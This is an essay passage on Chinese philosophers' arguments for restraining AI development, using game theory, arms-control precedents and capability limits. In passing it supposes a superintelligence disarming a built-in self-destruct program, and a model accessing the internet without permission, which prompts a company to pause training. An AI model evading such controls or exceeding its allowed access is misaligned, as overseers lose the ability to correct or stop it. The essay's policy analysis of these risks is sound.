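He Huaihong's worry about humans losing command to AI might assume human supremacy, but the danger does not depend on that assumption. A deer has reason to avoid a wolf without believing itself supreme. Likewise, the duty not to kill the innocent, on which He Huaihong builds his ethics, does not require a belief that humans stand above everything else. He can make a narrower and stronger claim than the one about losing command if he gives up the demand that humans rule and keeps the demand that nothing they make should destroy or enslave them.

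The traditions Song describes also offer reasons to restrain AI. She writes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for natural ways of life means guiding it and sometimes suppressing it, as many Chinese philosophers have urged. Confucians are the most alarmed, because machines that provide companionship or look after the old could weaken the family ties on which their ethics rests. Song's suggestion that humans themselves "may be the crux of the problem" is very close to He Huaihong's view.

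Peng's conscious machine poses a difficulty for He Huaihong's rule that the living should guide all things. The rule works well for engines and data centres, which are clearly things. A machine that could suffer would not be biologically alive, but it would be hard to call it merely a thing, and the rule does not specify how to classify it.

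## What self-restraint would require and whether it can work

He Huaihong ends the abstract of his 2021 article with cautiously worded remedies. People can "consider" accepting basic universal norms to bind their conduct. Their values need "some adjustment" (有所调整), away from the single-minded pursuit of control over things and bodily satisfaction and toward a richer spiritual life. They could improve in cycles and keep restoring the balance instead of advancing endlessly in one direction. The English abstract has "sustainable balance", which sounds like a state that people could reach and keep, but the Chinese phrase (不断地平衡) means balancing over and over, presumably because each new advance upsets the previous balance.

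The abstract does not say who must exercise this self-restraint, but He Huaihong's ethics suggests that everyone is bound by basic norms and that people whose work puts others at risk have greater duties. He judged the teacher who fled the Sichuan earthquake by the duties of a teacher. By the same reasoning, an engineer who trains a powerful AI system has duties that someone who only chats with it does not. Companies can include those duties in their rules, and states can make them law.

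Individuals would mainly have to make the change of values themselves. Under He Huaihong's principles, a government may not force anyone to prefer poetry to shopping, though it can fund libraries and shorten the working week. Companies would find the change harder, because shareholders who invested for growth will replace managers who lose interest in it. Rebalancing needs someone with the authority to stop work already under way, which in practice means governments, and company heads within their own laboratories.

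A norm against killing can bear on a system that will probably harm nobody, because most societies also forbid people to take serious risks with the lives of others. The police arrest drunk drivers even though most of them get home without hitting anyone. A comparable duty for AI developers would be not to build a system that could kill large numbers of people unless they can show that they are able to stop it. People would argue about what counts as showing this, as they once argued about how much drink is too much for a driver. Legislators settled that argument by setting an alcohol limit that the police could measure.

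### Limits on machines and on research

He Huaihong's abstract proposes no limits on machines themselves, but other Chinese philosophers have proposed some. Hou describes a 2016 proposal by Du Yanyong to build ethics into AI products, restrict what people may use AI for, and cap its level of intelligence. Du thought AI would bring unforeseeable risks even if it never overtook humans. Restricting uses, for example by keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, leaves the capability in place for anyone who breaks the rule. A cap on intelligence removes the capability, along with whatever good it would have done. He Huaihong can accept that loss more easily than most, since he does not regard every increase in control over things as a gain.

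Chen Xiaoping, who chairs the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, rejects slowing down. In Hou's account, Chen argues that every new industry has problems at first, that only further development can solve them, and that holding an industry back delays the solutions. This is often true of faults that show up in use, such as a speech program that misunderstands regional accents, but it is a poor guide to a failure from which nobody could recover.

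Wang and Zhang (2026), two philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, argue in *The "Possibility" and "Oughtness" of AI Development* that people should not build everything that AI makes possible. They take the cook in the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, who carves oxen with great skill, and imagine an intelligent knife that finds every joint and cuts even better. To justify its price, the knife would need a central slaughterhouse, with oxen shipped in from all over the country and beef shipped back out. The cook works cheaply and on the spot, and the work is good for body and mind.

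The example is too easy, because nobody would buy a knife that cost more than it saved. A cheap knife is a harder case, because the only argument against it would be the cook's own well-being, which customers do not pay for.

Wang and Zhang want experts to evaluate each direction of research in advance and halt some. They expect engineers, managers and officials to look mostly at the benefits, and humanities scholars and the public to worry about morals without finding where the trouble lies in the technology. They therefore want engineers and ethicists to do the evaluation together. Once a project is running, ethics reviewers would watch the risky or disputed parts and adjust the pace, so that AI takes over human abilities only gradually. People would also reflect at intervals, keeping some "psychological distance" from AI and looking for other ways to live and work where necessary.

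This comes close to turning He Huaihong's cycles into a routine, but it works only while people can still reverse their decisions. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so it has to review a downloadable model before releasing it.

Wang and Zhang also share his view that outside control is not enough. They argue that engineers bent on improper gain will find a way around each layer of supervision, and that users without self-control are easy to manipulate. When schools and parents cut off a teenager's internet access, they rarely cure the dependence.

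They disagree with him, however, about the largest danger, and think that people who fear AI will rule humanity have turned it into a god. In their view, AI imitates part of the brain's left hemisphere and the slow, deliberate thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called "System 2". Intuition and imagination, they say, belong to the right hemisphere and the limbic system, and AI cannot replace them even in principle. But Kahneman did not assign his two systems to the two halves of the brain, and neural networks are very good at the fast pattern recognition that he put in System 1. AI has also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. If reviewers ruled out a loss of control in advance, they would have no reason to look for one.

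### Two rival developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, could each build a powerful system that neither knows how to control. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B, on an invented scale that already takes the danger into account.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **A goes ahead** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by holding back and 7 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 3 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go ahead and get 3 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

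Now suppose the heads of both companies come to hate releasing something they cannot control, and this lowers the value of going ahead by 2 points for each of them. Going ahead alone is then worth 5, and neither wants to cheat a rival who holds back. But if B goes ahead, A still gets 1 by following and 0 by staying behind. With these numbers, each company will hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If conscience lowered the value of going ahead by more than 3 points for A, A would hold back whatever B did, but a less scrupulous B could then build the dangerous system alone.

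Customers can have a similar effect. If they wanted the product less, a company that went ahead alone might earn 5 instead of 7. A change of values like the one He Huaihong recommends could therefore remove the temptation to break a truce. It would do less to reduce the fear of being left with nothing, which people can feel without being greedy and which is probably stronger between armies than between companies.

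An enforceable agreement has to deal with that fear. Suppose neither company has any conscience, but a regulator catches half of violations and fines the offender 4 points. Going ahead alone is then worth 5 on average, so each company keeps the agreement as long as the other does. To hold A back even when B is cheating, the fine must be more than 6. The regulator must also be able to tell what a company is training, and no regulator has such powers across borders. Within one country, competition law may stop rivals from agreeing among themselves to withhold a product.

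Self-restraint becomes harder as the number of developers grows. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, there would be only about a 35% chance that all ten did.

Zhao Tingyang, whose essay on technological progress as a gamble appeared in the same 2020 volume as He Huaihong's, argues that choices which are rational for each person do not add up to a rational choice for humanity, and that democratic voting does not fix this. He takes the idea of *shengsheng* (生生), the continuing and flourishing of life, from the Book of Changes and draws a limit from it: nobody may develop a technology that could destroy the species or its civilization. He argues that unlimited progress has succeeded so far because it had not yet reached that limit.

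Zhao Tingyang considers building a self-destruct program into any superintelligence, which would go off if the machine tried to alter the program. But he thinks the machine might work out how to disarm it, or might destroy itself after people had come to depend on it for everything, which would destroy their civilization too. He concludes that only a ban on all-powerful AI capable of reflecting on itself would be safe. He thinks ethics has very little force once capital, technology and political power have joined together, so the ban would need a worldwide political order, which he calls *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven").

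He is right that good intentions do not solve the dilemma, but his solution goes further than the problem requires. Two rival developers need inspectors they both trust, which does not require a world constitution. If states cannot agree to limit one technology, they are even less likely to agree to share a government. A world authority strong enough to stop research anywhere would also hold the kind of power that He Huaihong argues for restraining in his political writings.

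Others have called for a ban without a new world order. According to China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), some scientists, including AI pioneers, have backed an open letter asking for a temporary "prohibition" on developing superintelligence. The article introduces an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The Berggruen Institute notes that Zeng also contributed to the 2020 volume.

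### Whether people will give up power

He Huaihong's view of human nature seems to count against his remedies. If people are as limited as he thinks, it is hard to see why they would give up the greatest power they have ever had.

A good reply from his ethics is that basic prohibitions require far less of people than moral perfection does. Someone can go through life without killing or robbing anyone and still be vain, greedy and uninterested in philosophy. The Great Leap Forward depended on millions of farmers being unselfish, but a law against selling spoiled meat works even with greedy butchers, provided that inspectors visit the shops. Restraint over AI likewise requires developers to refrain from doing certain things, whatever their motives.

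But a simple duty can still be hard to keep. Most people hardly notice the prohibition on murder because they have little wish to kill anyone. Giving up a powerful AI system, however, could mean that a company loses its market, a state becomes less secure or a patient goes without a cure. The prohibition on murder also still works despite hundreds of thousands of breaches a year, because each murderer kills few people. A prohibition on building something that could kill everyone might fail after one breach. Human weakness is therefore a much bigger problem for a rule that everyone must keep than for one that most people must keep.

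The reply therefore works best while few people can break the rule. Training the most capable AI models still takes data centres that only a few companies and states can afford, and inspectors can find buildings of that size. As costs fall, more people will be able to train such models, and restraint will depend on the character of people inspectors don't know about.

People who know their own weakness can also bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast before the ship came within hearing of the Sirens. Treaties and constitutions work in much the same way. This fits He Huaihong's view that people must build up restraint before they need it, but AI developers already face the temptation they would need to resist.

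### What earlier restraint depended on

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the gases that damage the ozone layer, and every member state of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that stay outside, and richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch. Both measures discourage countries from staying out. Scientists can also detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The treaty is the best evidence that humanity can withdraw a technology. But chemical companies found substitutes and people kept their refrigerators, so hardly anyone had to restrain their desires.

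Biologists gave up more of their freedom, but for a shorter time. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a halt to the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health then made safety guidelines a condition of its funding, and relaxed them when the risks turned out smaller than feared. Of the precedents, this one is closest to He Huaihong's repeated rebalancing.

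In those same years the Soviet Union was setting up a secret programme to develop biological weapons, partly through genetic engineering. It had signed a treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors. The Asilomar scientists could restrain people who wanted their colleagues' respect and their government's grants, but they had no power over an army.

Nuclear arms control shows that even armies can accept limits. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the missiles being destroyed. South Africa dismantled all six of its bombs around 1990. But the states that kept their weapons gave up only those they did not need, and they can still destroy each other. The remaining warheads could kill hundreds of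 millions of people, and New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian long-range arsenals, expired in February 2026.

### Pauses and limits for AI developers

The simplest thing an AI developer can do is pause. Suppose a company stops training its strongest models for two weeks because one of them accessed the internet without permission. Its engineers fix the flaw that allowed this, and its managers then decide for themselves when to resume training.

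A company that paused for two weeks after a failure, without being legally required to, would be giving up some time for safety. But the failure would already have happened, and a rival would gain little in two weeks. So short a pause wouldn't show that the company would hold back for a year.

The two imaginary developers need something more lasting. They could agree on a limit on their models' capabilities and let either developer exceed it only after it has shown that its safeguards are adequate. They could then raise the limit in steps as safeguards improved.

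Inspectors would have to measure capability to enforce such a limit. One possible measure is *perplexity*, a number that shows how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit would therefore have a reason to do more of this training.

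Arms negotiators have met the same difficulty. After the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their missile launchers in 1972, both put more warheads on each missile. The objection is serious, but it applies to the measure rather than the idea of a limit, and a broader set of tests might answer it. The developers would still need someone else to run those tests and a way to bring in laboratories that would rather not take part.
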